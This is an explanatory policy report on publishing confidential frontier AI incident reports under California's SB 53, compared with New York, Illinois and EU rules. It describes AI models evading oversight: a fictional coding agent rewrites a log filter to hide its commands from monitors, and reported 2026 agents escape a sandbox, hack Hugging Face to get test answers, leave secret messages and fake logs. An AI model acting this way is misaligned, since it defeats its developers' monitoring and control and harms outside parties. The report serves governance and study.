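# Publishing confidential frontier AI incident and risk reports in anonymized, aggregate form

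## How confidential AI reports can become public information

In confidential incident reporting, companies or workers tell a public authority about accidents, failures and near misses, and the authority keeps the individual reports out of public view. Aviation, medicine and telecommunications have used it for decades, and some American states have now extended it to the companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence models. An authority can publish what it has learned in anonymized, aggregate form by removing names and combining the reports. In California, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must do this every year, and its first report is due on 1 January 2027. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws that include incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states by the think tank AEI.

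### Who reports, and what

The Californian definitions come from the state legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September. A frontier developer is a company or person that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later training counts towards the total, so a company can pass the threshold by training an older model further. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

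Every frontier developer must tell Cal OES about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The law has four categories of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded control.
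- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Only the deception category requires no injury or damage, so a near miss would normally be reported under it. The report only has to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally.

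Large frontier developers also file summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from models their staff use in-house, perhaps before releasing them to customers. They file these summaries every three months by default, but can set another reasonable schedule. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements when they narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns. California's annual report must cover the incidents but need not cover these summaries.

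### The argument for collecting reports

In September 2024 Newsom vetoed a stricter AI safety bill, SB 1047, and asked three academics to lead a study of what the state should do instead. He later wrote in *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) that SB 53 built on the study's recommendations. The study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), started from the premise that outsiders knew little. It cited a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for measures against those risks, and 15% for the effects of models once in use, the lowest of any area.

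Some harms appear only when people use a model, so testing before release cannot catch them. Bommasani and colleagues therefore proposed adverse event reporting, a term from medicine for an ongoing system that collects reports of harms and malfunctions after a product's release. Nobody has to list the dangers in advance, because the regulator defines an event by its bad outcome and learns the causes from the reports. Pooled reports can also reveal a weakness shared by several companies' systems, which each company alone would have seen as one odd failure. The burden on a company is small, since it has to report only when something happens.

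The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act before the evidence is in may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may leave society exposed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to ease this dilemma by generating evidence for later policy. Any public report drawn from the confidential ones can therefore be fairly judged by whether policymakers would know more after reading it.

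No comparable AI reporting system existed to measure in 2025, so Bommasani and colleagues argued for reporting by analogy with aviation, vaccines and cybersecurity. They also drew warnings from those fields. Loose criteria can bury important reports under trivial ones, so they advised starting with a narrow set of harms and widening it after periodic review. Review is also expensive. The estimated cost of handling mandatory reports for the federal cybersecurity agency runs into the billions of dollars over ten years, though Bommasani and colleagues thought the benefits were probably far larger. Compliance can be poor even where the law requires reporting, as with reactions to vaccines.

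They leaned towards publishing disclosures in general, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm. But they accepted confidentiality for incident reports to protect proprietary information, and suggested that agencies might be allowed to pass anonymized findings to other developers who could use them. The totals in an annual report to legislators will not help developers much, because developers want to know how a failure happened.

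### Why companies want the reports kept secret

A report on how a model got around a monitoring system may have to describe that system, which rivals could then copy and attackers could study. The report could also become evidence in a lawsuit, and news coverage of it could drive away customers.

The California Legislature exempted both kinds of report from the state's Public Records Act. It had to justify this limit on the public's constitutional right of access to official records, and the only reason it gave was that the reports may hold information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". Elsewhere, the law requires Cal OES to leave information out of its annual report on grounds that include trade secrets and cybersecurity, but not liability or embarrassment. A company worried about a lawsuit or its reputation therefore has to rely on the annual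 report being anonymized.

How much information needs protecting is debatable. Bommasani and colleagues point out that publishing what competitors already know does a company very little harm, and that general descriptions of a risk can usually be published safely, especially if other models have shown the same problem. They would withhold details of an unfixed vulnerability until the people who can fix it have been notified. They say companies can still share commercial information that is too sensitive to publish with the government, provided the government keeps it secure.

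### One incident in four forms

Larkspur Systems, a fictional frontier developer, uses its model Larkspur 4 as a coding agent on its own computers. The model rewrites a filter so that its commands no longer reach the staff who monitor it. Nine days later, an engineer notices that the log server is filling up too slowly and finds the change. The company classifies the event as deception and reports it. An authority could make this public in four ways.

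| Form | What the public would read |
|---|---|
| Named report | On 9 March 2026 Larkspur Systems found that Larkspur 4, working as a coding agent inside the company, had rewritten a log filter and hidden its own commands from monitoring staff for nine days. |
| De-identified account | A model working as an internal coding agent changed a logging rule and hid its commands from its developer for over a week. An engineer noticed that the logs were growing too slowly. The developer has moved the rules to a system the model cannot edit. |
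| Aggregate count | Incidents reviewed in 2026: seven. Deception of the developer: three, of which two arose in internal use. |
| General lesson | Developers should keep monitoring logs where the monitored model cannot change them. |

A reader of the named report can compare the event with Larkspur's safety promises and question the company about it. Companies sometimes publish such accounts themselves. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one from October 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was meant to fill in a practice form, but the form had failed to load.

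Engineers elsewhere can learn from the de-identified account how the model hid its activity and what gave it away, but not whether the same developer had a similar failure last year. The count shows roughly how common a type of incident is, but not how it happens. Even estimating how common it is requires a denominator, such as hours of model use, because three cases would be alarming in a thousand hours but might not be in a billion. A company can act on the general lesson the same day, but nobody outside the authority can tell whether it is based on one case or twenty, or whether the authority drew the right conclusion.

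De-identification and aggregation are separate operations. To de-identify a report, an editor removes names and revealing details so that the account can be published. Aggregation combines many reports into counts, rates or common findings. An authority can publish de-identified reports without aggregating them, as the Aviation Safety Reporting System does for American aviation. It can also aggregate reports without de-identifying them, for example in a table of incidents by named company. California's law calls for both operations. Aggregation does not make reports anonymous by itself, because a table cell with only one incident still describes a particular party's incident.

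### From submission to publication

Larkspur finds the altered filter on 9 March, so it has until 24 March to report. If the incident had posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have had 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Larkspur files through a secure portal. The portal's public page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, invites both developers and members of the public to submit reports in confidence.

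A reviewer must then decide whether the event fits a legal category and whether another report already describes it. Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review reports from the public, and its annual report includes only reviewed incidents. The depth of the review is less certain. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) observes that the state laws require developers to report incidents but leave open what investigation follows and what evidence developers must keep. The account of a reviewed incident may therefore rest on little more than the company's own short statement.

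An editor then removes the names of the company and the model, followed by exact dates and product details. It is harder to decide whether to keep facts that both explain the failure and help identify the company. If Larkspur's engineers have given public talks about their unusual log filter, mentioning the filter may be enough to identify the company, but without that detail other developers have nothing to check.

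To pool the reports, staff sort them into categories and count the reports in each. The choice of categories determines much of what readers can learn. For example, a "deception" category might include both Larkspur's hidden commands and a model that lied about finishing a safety check, even though the two failures have different remedies.

After counting the reports, the authority removes whatever the law forbids it to publish. It may also apply small-cell suppression, which means leaving a table entry blank because it covers too few reports or companies. Counting has to come first because it shows which entries are too small to publish safely. The authority then publishes the report, which in California goes to the Legislature and the Governor.

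The companies that filed reports will read the published report too. If journalists work out that Larkspur was the source, its lawyers may read the four categories more narrowly next time. If Larkspur finds a useful warning drawn from another company's failure, it has a reason to keep reporting. Bommasani and colleagues found that reporting systems work best where companies and regulators want to control the same risk, or where the law offers people who report some protection in exchange for candour. Some industries go further and have a trusted intermediary handle the reports, separate from the regulator that can punish companies. California partly separates these roles. Cal OES receives the incident reports and only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, but Cal OES may pass reports on to other state agencies.

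### Who reads the result

Legislators want to know whether the law is catching the right events and whether to change it, and they may decide before the first annual report comes out. In the Governor of California's November press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state recommended expanding incident reporting and adding a power to order an emergency shutdown. Rival developers care about causes, and a good de-identified account serves them nearly as well as a named one. Researchers can use either accounts of incidents or totals, provided the categories stay the same from year to year. Insurers need to know how often incidents happen and how large the losses are. From anonymous totals, they could at best set a price for the industry as a whole, and couldn't charge careless companies more than careful ones. The public has the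 most to lose from anonymity, because many people will want to know whether to trust the company whose product they use, and they can't learn that from an anonymized total.

Anonymizing and aggregating reports is easier in aviation, where pilots, controllers and mechanics across many airlines file them all the time. An anonymous account could have come from any of a great many people, and a yearly table has large numbers in it. Frontier AI has few companies. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, which is a rough guide to the size of the field but not a count of the companies under SB 53. Reportable events are also rare, largely because of how the law defines them. In November, the Governor of California referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.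 Yet SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, which *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) places among the first of this kind. If Cal OES receives only two or three reports in a year, a reader who follows the news may be able to match each one to a company whatever the editor deletes, and blanking out the small entries could leave the table empty.

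## What state laws and the EU require to be published

SB 53 covers California's annual incident report in three short paragraphs. Cal OES must "produce a report with anonymized and aggregated information about critical safety incidents" that it has reviewed since the previous report. Apart from a list of exclusions, the law leaves nearly everything else to the office, including the report's length and how to sort the incidents. The law also requires the Attorney General to report each year on what AI companies' employees disclose, but it requires no public report on companies' risk assessments of the models they use in-house. New York, Illinois and the European Union collect much the same information but have different rules about what the public sees.

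### What the incident report must contain

The act does not define "anonymized". An anonymized report could hide only individual people, such as the Larkspur engineer who found the altered filter, or it could hide the company as well. Legislators probably expected it to hide the company. In a September 2025 analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) told them that the public summaries would not reveal "which frontier developer the report concerns". A court may consult such an analysis if a law's wording is ambiguous, but the analysis is not itself law.

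The act also sets no standard for how well Cal OES must hide a company's identity. The office could delete only the name, or it could also remove any details that would let a well-informed reader identify the company, which would mean publishing much less.

The act doesn't define "aggregated" either. A yearly total or a table of incidents by category clearly qualifies, but it is unclear whether Cal OES may also include a de-identified account of a single incident, like the one about Larkspur's log filter. A strict reading would exclude such accounts, because all the information would have to be both anonymized and aggregated. A looser reading is that the act requires a report "with" anonymized and aggregated information but allows other material that doesn't fall under the exclusions. The looser reading has some support in the act, which calls for a liberal interpretation that serves its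 purposes and lists public information sharing among the main ways to increase transparency. But an office worried about complaints from companies may prefer the strict reading, and the act has no penalty for publishing too little.

The act also sets no minimum content for what Cal OES publishes. "Cal OES reviewed seven critical safety incidents in 2026" would arguably satisfy it, without the number of companies involved, the harm done or the causes. Cal OES should at least have enough information for a simple table, because each incident report has to give the reasons the event qualifies and whether it was associated with internal use. Causes are harder to tabulate, since a company can leave them out of its short statement.

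An incident goes in the report for the year in which Cal OES reviews it. Suppose Larkspur reports a second incident on 20 December 2026 and Cal OES reviews it in January 2027. The incident then goes in the report due in January 2028. The act sets no deadline for the review, so the yearly totals will partly reflect how fast the office works, and a sudden rise could just mean that staff had cleared a backlog.

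Cal OES also does not have to count the reports it rejects. If companies and members of the public sent in 30 reports and the office decided 28 fell outside the legal definition, it could publish a total of two. The 28 rejected reports would be more useful to legislators who want to know whether the definition is too narrow.

Developers might not have to report some incidents to Cal OES. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter. A developer can then comply with SB 53's reporting rules by following the federal ones, which might not require it to notify California. Cal OES's annual report covers only incidents the office has reviewed, so it would omit an incident reported only to a federal agency, unless that agency passed the report on.

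Cal OES therefore has a great deal of discretion. Ziosi argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad, and the first annual report will be an early model for other authorities to copy or avoid.

### What Cal OES must leave out

The report must not include information that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. Cal OES must also leave out information that any other state or federal law prohibits it from publishing.

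In the Larkspur case, the design of the company's monitoring system might be a trade secret. Publishing the exact command that rewrote the filter could compromise the company's cybersecurity if the weakness still exists. The public safety exclusion would matter more for an incident in which a model helped someone make a weapon, because a detailed account could help the next person do it. The national security exclusion might apply if a defence agency was using the model at the time.

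The exclusions cover information that "would compromise" one of these interests, so a remote possibility of harm should not be enough. The number of incidents in a year, or the share that arose in internal use, seems very unlikely to reveal a trade secret or help an attacker. The exclusions should therefore have little effect on totals and a much larger effect on accounts of how an incident happened.

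Cal OES does not have to explain what it leaves out of its report. SB 53 is stricter with companies, which may redact the safety documents they publish on similar grounds but must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. If the state's first report is two pages long, readers will not know whether there was little to report or Cal OES withheld most of it. Cal OES could easily solve this by noting how much it removed and on what grounds.

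The act does not set out how the office should decide what counts as a trade secret. Emergency management staff are unlikely to know which parts of a monitoring system Larkspur's rivals already use, so they will probably have to ask Larkspur. The company would then have some influence over an account of its own failure, and an incentive to claim that as much as possible is secret.

### Who can see the original reports

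Under SB 53, the California Public Records Act does not cover employee disclosures or the two kinds of report that companies file. The exemption applies to each document as a whole, so a journalist has no right even to a redacted copy.

An exemption from the Public Records Act removes the duty to release a record but does not prohibit its release. SB 53 does not explicitly prohibit releasing incident reports either. But Cal OES offers confidentiality on its reporting page, and a company that filed on those terms would have good reason to object if the office released its report.

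Cal OES and the Attorney General may each pass individual incident reports and employee disclosures, without first removing names, to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". A legislator could therefore learn that Larkspur's model had hidden its commands, while the public learned only that the state had reviewed three deception incidents.

The officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security before forwarding a report. This is weaker than the rule for the annual report, because they can consider the risks and still send the sensitive details. That makes sense in an emergency, when a health department might need to know exactly which pathogen a model had described. But confidentiality then depends partly on the recipients, and SB 53 has no rules for what they do with a report. Its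 exemption from disclosure also applies only to California's records law. A federal agency with a copy would have to answer requests under the federal Freedom of Information Act, which has its own exemption for confidential business information.

It is unclear whether "appropriate state agencies" includes agencies of other states. This matters because a company may have to report the same incident in several states. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. The public would not see those reports, but the states could at least check whether they were counting the same incident.

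### How the annual report reaches the public

SB 53 requires Cal OES to send its annual incident report to the Legislature and the Governor. It does not itself require the office to post the report online, but it does require the office to follow California's *Government Code section 9795*, which sets the procedure for reports that agencies owe to the Legislature. Under subdivision (d), a state agency must post such a report on its website and include in the report a web address for downloading it and a telephone number for ordering a paper copy. The annual incident report will therefore be public, as will the Attorney General's report, which follows the same procedure.

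Other California agencies already work this way. The Department of Health Care Services' *Reports to the Legislature Archive* cites a 2010 law as requiring that reports to the Legislature be available on the department's website.

Section 9795 also requires each report to have a summary of no more than one page, which the agency sends to every legislator. Legislators receive the full report only if they ask for it, so if Cal OES puts only a total in the summary, many may never see more than that.

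The public can check whether the report is late, because the Legislative Counsel, who heads the Legislature's legal office, must keep an online list of the reports that agencies owe. According to a provision reproduced by the legal website FindLaw, the list must show each report's due date and filing date. The list also clarifies the deadline in SB 53, which requires a report "beginning January 1, 2027". That phrase could mean on that day or at some point from then on, and the act uses the clearer "on or before" for a different report, by the Department of Technology. The list's entry for the incident report, State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives the due date as 1 January 2027 and the same day in each later year.

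The first report has not yet appeared. In August 2026 the state's list showed no filing, and Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* page had nothing on frontier AI. The office has no obligation to publish early. It has experience with reports of this kind, since the same page includes several by its cybersecurity centre, whose web page includes the AI reporting portal.

### The Attorney General's report on employee disclosures

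Employees may know about dangers that their company has not reported. SB 53 protects staff whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. The same protection covers reports to a federal authority or to certain people inside the company.

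From 1 January 2027 the Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the employee disclosures the office has reviewed. The exclusions are the same as for the incident report, plus one that protects the employee's confidentiality. This protection matters because the teams responsible for catastrophic risk can be small, and a sentence about an employee who objected to the testing of a particular model might let colleagues guess who it was.

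The employee report could show things that the incident report cannot, because employees can raise a danger before anything has gone wrong and can report that their company has broken the law by keeping an incident from Cal OES. If Larkspur had decided not to report its altered filter, an engineer on its safety team could have told the Attorney General. Readers might then see no deception incidents in the annual incident report but an allegation of failure to report in the annual employee report, which would be a useful warning that the incident total was too low.

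The Attorney General's report may not give readers such a warning. As with incidents, SB 53 sets no minimum content, so the Attorney General could publish a single number that combines serious allegations with trivial ones. The act requires Cal OES to review every incident report from a developer, but it does not require the Attorney General to review every employee disclosure, and only reviewed disclosures go into the Attorney General's report. Nobody has to reconcile the two annual reports, so one event could appear in both without any sign that it was the same event.

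### Internal-use risk summaries stay secret

The rules restrict disclosure of internal-use risk summaries much more. The annual report does not have to cover them, and the public has no right to any information drawn from them.

Other public bodies may not see the summaries either. The provision that allows reports to be passed on covers incident reports and employee disclosures but does not mention internal-use summaries. Inside Cal OES, only staff with "a specific need to know" may have access. The act does not provide for the Legislature to receive even an anonymized version. Cal OES could probably announce how many summaries it had received without giving anyone access to them, but it does not have to.

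The need-to-know rule may also cover some incident reports. It applies to "any reports related to internal use of frontier models", and both Larkspur's quarterly summary and its report on the altered filter fit that description. Cal OES would still have to include the incident in its annual report, but fewer of its staff could read the original report.

Large developers do have to publish some related information. Each must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades its overseers. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments for that model. If Larkspur never released its coding agent, the public could read about the company's method but would not see its findings on the agent.

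### How the bill changed in 2025

The early July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required a large developer to post any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use on its own website, on a schedule it set in advance. The developer could have redacted sensitive parts if it explained why. People could have read Larkspur's assessment under Larkspur's name. In its July analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called this disclosure particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before a company releases a model. The committee expected the assessments to help experts and the public prepare.

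The same version had no annual incident report. Companies would have sent incident reports to the Attorney General, who alone would have seen them. The committee worried that other officials who could respond to a danger might never hear of it. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to add an annual report and the power to share individual reports within government. The phrase "anonymized and aggregated" comes from that amendment, and the committee said at the time that the public version would hide the developer's identity.

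By September, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed it again, the bill had changed in several ways that affect what the public sees.

| Information | July 2025, with the committee's amendments | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incidents | The Attorney General publishes an anonymized annual report | Cal OES publishes an anonymized annual report |
| Employee disclosures | The same report covers them | The Attorney General covers them in a separate anonymized report |
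| Independent audits | The same report covers summaries of them; audits start in 2030 | The law requires no audits |
| Internal-use risk assessments | Companies publish them, with redactions | Companies send confidential summaries to Cal OES |

Dropping the audits probably affects the annual report more than changing who writes it. Auditors would have checked every year whether each large developer was following its own safety protocol, and the developer would have sent a short summary of the result to the Attorney General. The public report could then have included information about the industry even in a year without incidents, whereas under the enacted law, the report for a year without reviewed incidents could be nearly empty.

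### New York and Illinois

The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators replaced its original text with a version much closer to California's SB 53, and part of the statement of purpose matches SB 53 almost word for word. The act's *Section 1422* requires the same four pieces of information about an incident as SB 53. It also requires large developers to send a state office summaries of their internal-use risk assessments.

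New York's deadline is shorter, at 72 hours instead of 15 days. This helps the state respond, but the first report may contain less about causes because the company has had less time to investigate. The public will not be able to request the reports because they are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the news site Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Companies must publish model transparency reports, and the large ones must also publish a safety framework and register with the state. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025, her office said a new oversight office would issue annual reports.

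*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* also says the state office may consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would improve safety and transparency, and gives information produced after a critical safety incident as one example. The office could perhaps require a company to publish its own account of what went wrong once the danger had passed. The account would name the company, since the section does not restrict publication to anonymized information. By contrast, SB 53's incident-reporting section lets Cal OES make regulations only to designate federal standards. Californians who want more detail than Cal OES chooses to give them may have to ask the Legislature to change the law.

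Illinois requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management and homeland security agency (IEMA-OHS) and the Attorney General, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Summaries of internal-use risk go to IEMA-OHS. The definition of an incident in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* closely follows California's.

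The biggest difference is that Illinois kept the independent audits that California dropped. LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a summary of the bill, lists annual third-party audits and rules for publishing their results. The law firm Morrison Foerster expects the first audits in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Each audit covers one company's safety practices, so the published results describe an identifiable company, though they may reveal little about any particular incident. Audits take place whether or not something has gone wrong, and there should be roughly one per large developer each year.

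John Bailey, who compared the three state laws for AEI, thinks mandated transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. One of his reasons is that it holds developers to their safety commitments. This is a good argument for publishing frameworks, transparency reports and audits, which readers can compare with a particular company's commitments. It is a weaker argument for publishing anonymized incident totals, because nobody outside government can tell from them which company broke its commitments.

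### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more models than California's law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that California's computing power threshold is ten times as high. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the companies behind the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and possible ways to correct them, without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

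The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show they are meeting their obligations. Under the Code, a company has two days to send a first report if an incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The report should describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause, and the company sends updates until it has resolved the incident. The AI Office should therefore receive much better information than Cal OES, which can require only a short plain statement.

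Neither the AI Act nor the Code requires the AI Office to publish an annual summary of incidents, anonymized or otherwise. Article 78 of the act requires officials to protect trade secrets, other confidential business information, and public and national security. It does not list company names among the things to protect, so it does not clearly prevent the Commission from naming a company that has had an incident. People can request documents under the EU's general access rules, but the Commission can refuse under those rules to protect commercial interests. Companies that follow the Code agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

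As a result, outsiders can struggle to learn whether a company has even made a report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses two OpenAI incidents from 2026. OpenAI did not report the first, which involved the software repository RubyGems. It has not said whether it reported the second, a breach of an Australian government health portal, and there is no public register of incident reports to check.

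In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 did not cover the hack, so it may be missing from California's annual report. OpenAI did notify the EU, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, but the EU has no annual report. GovAI adds that the public learned of this and other recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies themselves and the companies their agents had breached, rather than through the reporting laws.

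| Place | Who receives incident reports | Main documents that become public | Do they name companies? | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Cal OES, within 15 days | Company frameworks and transparency reports; annual state reports on incidents and employee disclosures | Company documents do; the state's reports do not | In force since January 2026; first state reports due 1 January 2027 |
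| New York | A state office, within 72 hours | Company frameworks and transparency reports; annual reports by the state office, which may also require more from companies | Company documents do | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | IEMA-OHS and the Attorney General, within 72 hours | Company frameworks, transparency reports and audit results | Company documents do | First audits in 2028 |
| European Union | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate, within 2 to 15 days under the Code | Summaries of company frameworks and model reports, where necessary | Company documents do | Duties in force since August 2025 |

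A company that operates in all four places may have to report one incident to five or more authorities. If several of them publish anonymized totals, readers should not add them together. Two deception incidents in California and two in New York could be four separate events or the same two, and without names or dates readers could not tell which.

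## Which incidents reach the authorities and can be counted

California's annual report can only count incidents that somebody noticed, recognized as reportable and reported, and that Cal OES then reviewed. A low total could therefore mean that little went wrong, or that most incidents were not counted. The legal definition of a critical safety incident probably excludes more incidents than any other factor. In 2026, models from several AI companies broke into other organizations' systems, and Cal OES took the view that OpenAI did not have to report the best-known case.

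### What counts as a critical safety incident

The four categories in SB 53 require very different amounts of harm. The examples below are invented.

| Category | Harm required | Would qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights | Death or any bodily injury | A thief uses stolen weights to disable hospital equipment, and a patient dies | A foreign intelligence service steals the weights, and nobody is hurt |
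| A catastrophic risk comes true | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage | A model acting without supervision attacks a power network and does $2 billion of damage | The same attack does $900 million of damage |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or any bodily injury | A model ignores its operators and changes the settings on a machine, which breaks a worker's wrist | A model ignores its operators and deletes a customer's database |
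| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk | Larkspur's coding agent hides its commands, and the way it does so shows such a risk | A model hides its commands in a test designed to see whether it would |

A cyberattack that causes $900 million in damage does not have to be reported unless the model also hurt someone or deceived its developer, even though an injury as small as a broken wrist can be enough. The second category of incident covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The act defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the possible loss, so the natural reading is that the actual loss must be that large. A looser reading would include smaller harm from an event that could easily have become catastrophic, but a company deciding whether to report has little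 reason to adopt it.

The California Legislature's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes a model's answer if people could find substantially the same information somewhere other than in an AI model. It excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute. Property can be intangible, so stolen data could count towards the $1 billion, but a fall in a company's share price could not.

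The act does not define "loss of control" or "deceptive techniques", and the developer first decides whether an incident fits either term. A large frontier developer that fails to make a required report risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty section does not cover them.

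SB 53's employee protections also use the term "critical safety incident", but define it more broadly. Under that definition, an incident can involve a model below the computing threshold, and a theft of weights counts even if it damages only property. The Attorney General's report on employee disclosures may therefore cover dangers that fall outside Cal OES's definition, though both reports use the same term.

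### Deadlines and the reporting form

Under the enacted text, the 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, although a California Assembly analysis described it as running from the incident itself. An incident that the developer never notices therefore has no deadline. The executive order that California issued in September refers to AI agents that worked to hack other companies, in some instances "undetected for months", so an incident from one year could easily appear in the next year's report.

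It is also unclear whether the 15 days begin when the company discovers the event or when it determines that the event qualifies. If Larkspur's engineers find the altered filter on 9 March but its lawyers don't decide until 30 March that the event qualifies, the company might argue that the 15 days began on 30 March. A slow legal review would then extend the deadline, so 9 March seems more consistent with the act's stated aim of timely reporting.

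When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an authority within 24 hours, but that authority may not be Cal OES. The wording is not entirely clear, but the company probably must also file the ordinary report, because the act requires developers to report "any" critical safety incident to Cal OES. If companies decide they don't have to, the most urgent incidents could be missing from the annual total.

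The reporting form needs to include only four fields: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short statement, and whether internal use was involved. Cal OES can use these fields to count incidents by month and by legal category, and to separate incidents involving internal use from the rest. The internal-use field would not distinguish incidents in safety tests from those in everyday staff work, although their causes and remedies may differ. The form also does not have to ask how much damage the incident did or how the developer noticed it. The four fields are a minimum, so Cal OES could add optional questions without new legislation.

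A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report, but does not have to. The annual figures could therefore reflect what companies understood in the first two weeks, before a full investigation.

### Reports that Cal OES may leave out

Cal OES does not have to review reports from the public. A company whose systems a model attacked could file as a member of the public, and it may know about the incident before the developer does. If Cal OES does not review the company's report, the annual total will omit the incident unless the developer also reports it. The total therefore depends mainly on developers' own reports.

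The act also encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold. If Cal OES includes these voluntary reports in its total, a company that submits many of them will make the industry look more dangerous. Cal OES could avoid this by counting voluntary reports separately.

Cal OES also needs a rule for what counts as a single incident. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. That looks like one incident because they shared a target and a purpose, but if the same agents had attacked a second company a week later, an office could reasonably count two. The act contains no such rule, so Cal OES could change how it counts incidents from year to year without anyone outside the office noticing.

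Some reports may never reach California, because Cal OES can let developers follow federal reporting rules instead. Any federal document it designates for this must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, and Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the document stops meeting the act's conditions.

A federal substitute for reporting incidents to California may be coming. At its first meeting in October, the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force on AI, assigned an official to set up incident reporting mechanisms, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). If Cal OES designated those mechanisms as a substitute, several large companies could switch in the same year, and California's total could fall sharply without any improvement in safety. Each company must first declare to Cal OES that it intends to use the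 federal route, so the office could publish the number of companies that had switched beside the total.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A developer working for a defence agency might therefore have no duty to report an incident to California if its contract forbids doing so.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to try to get the answers to the test.

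Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Pho's article in Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office told Pho that the law is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

Three of the four categories support Snow's answer. The attack had no reported deaths or injuries, which rules out the categories for model weights and loss of control. It involved a cyberattack without human supervision, one of the kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, but nobody has reported damage near $1 billion.

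The deception category is much less clear. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* omits this category, describing the law as covering only death, injury and catastrophic harm. According to the research nonprofit METR, the agents left secret messages for each other inside OpenAI's systems and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log that the developer uses for monitoring looks like a deceptive technique against the developer, even if the agents' ultimate aim was to cheat on the test.

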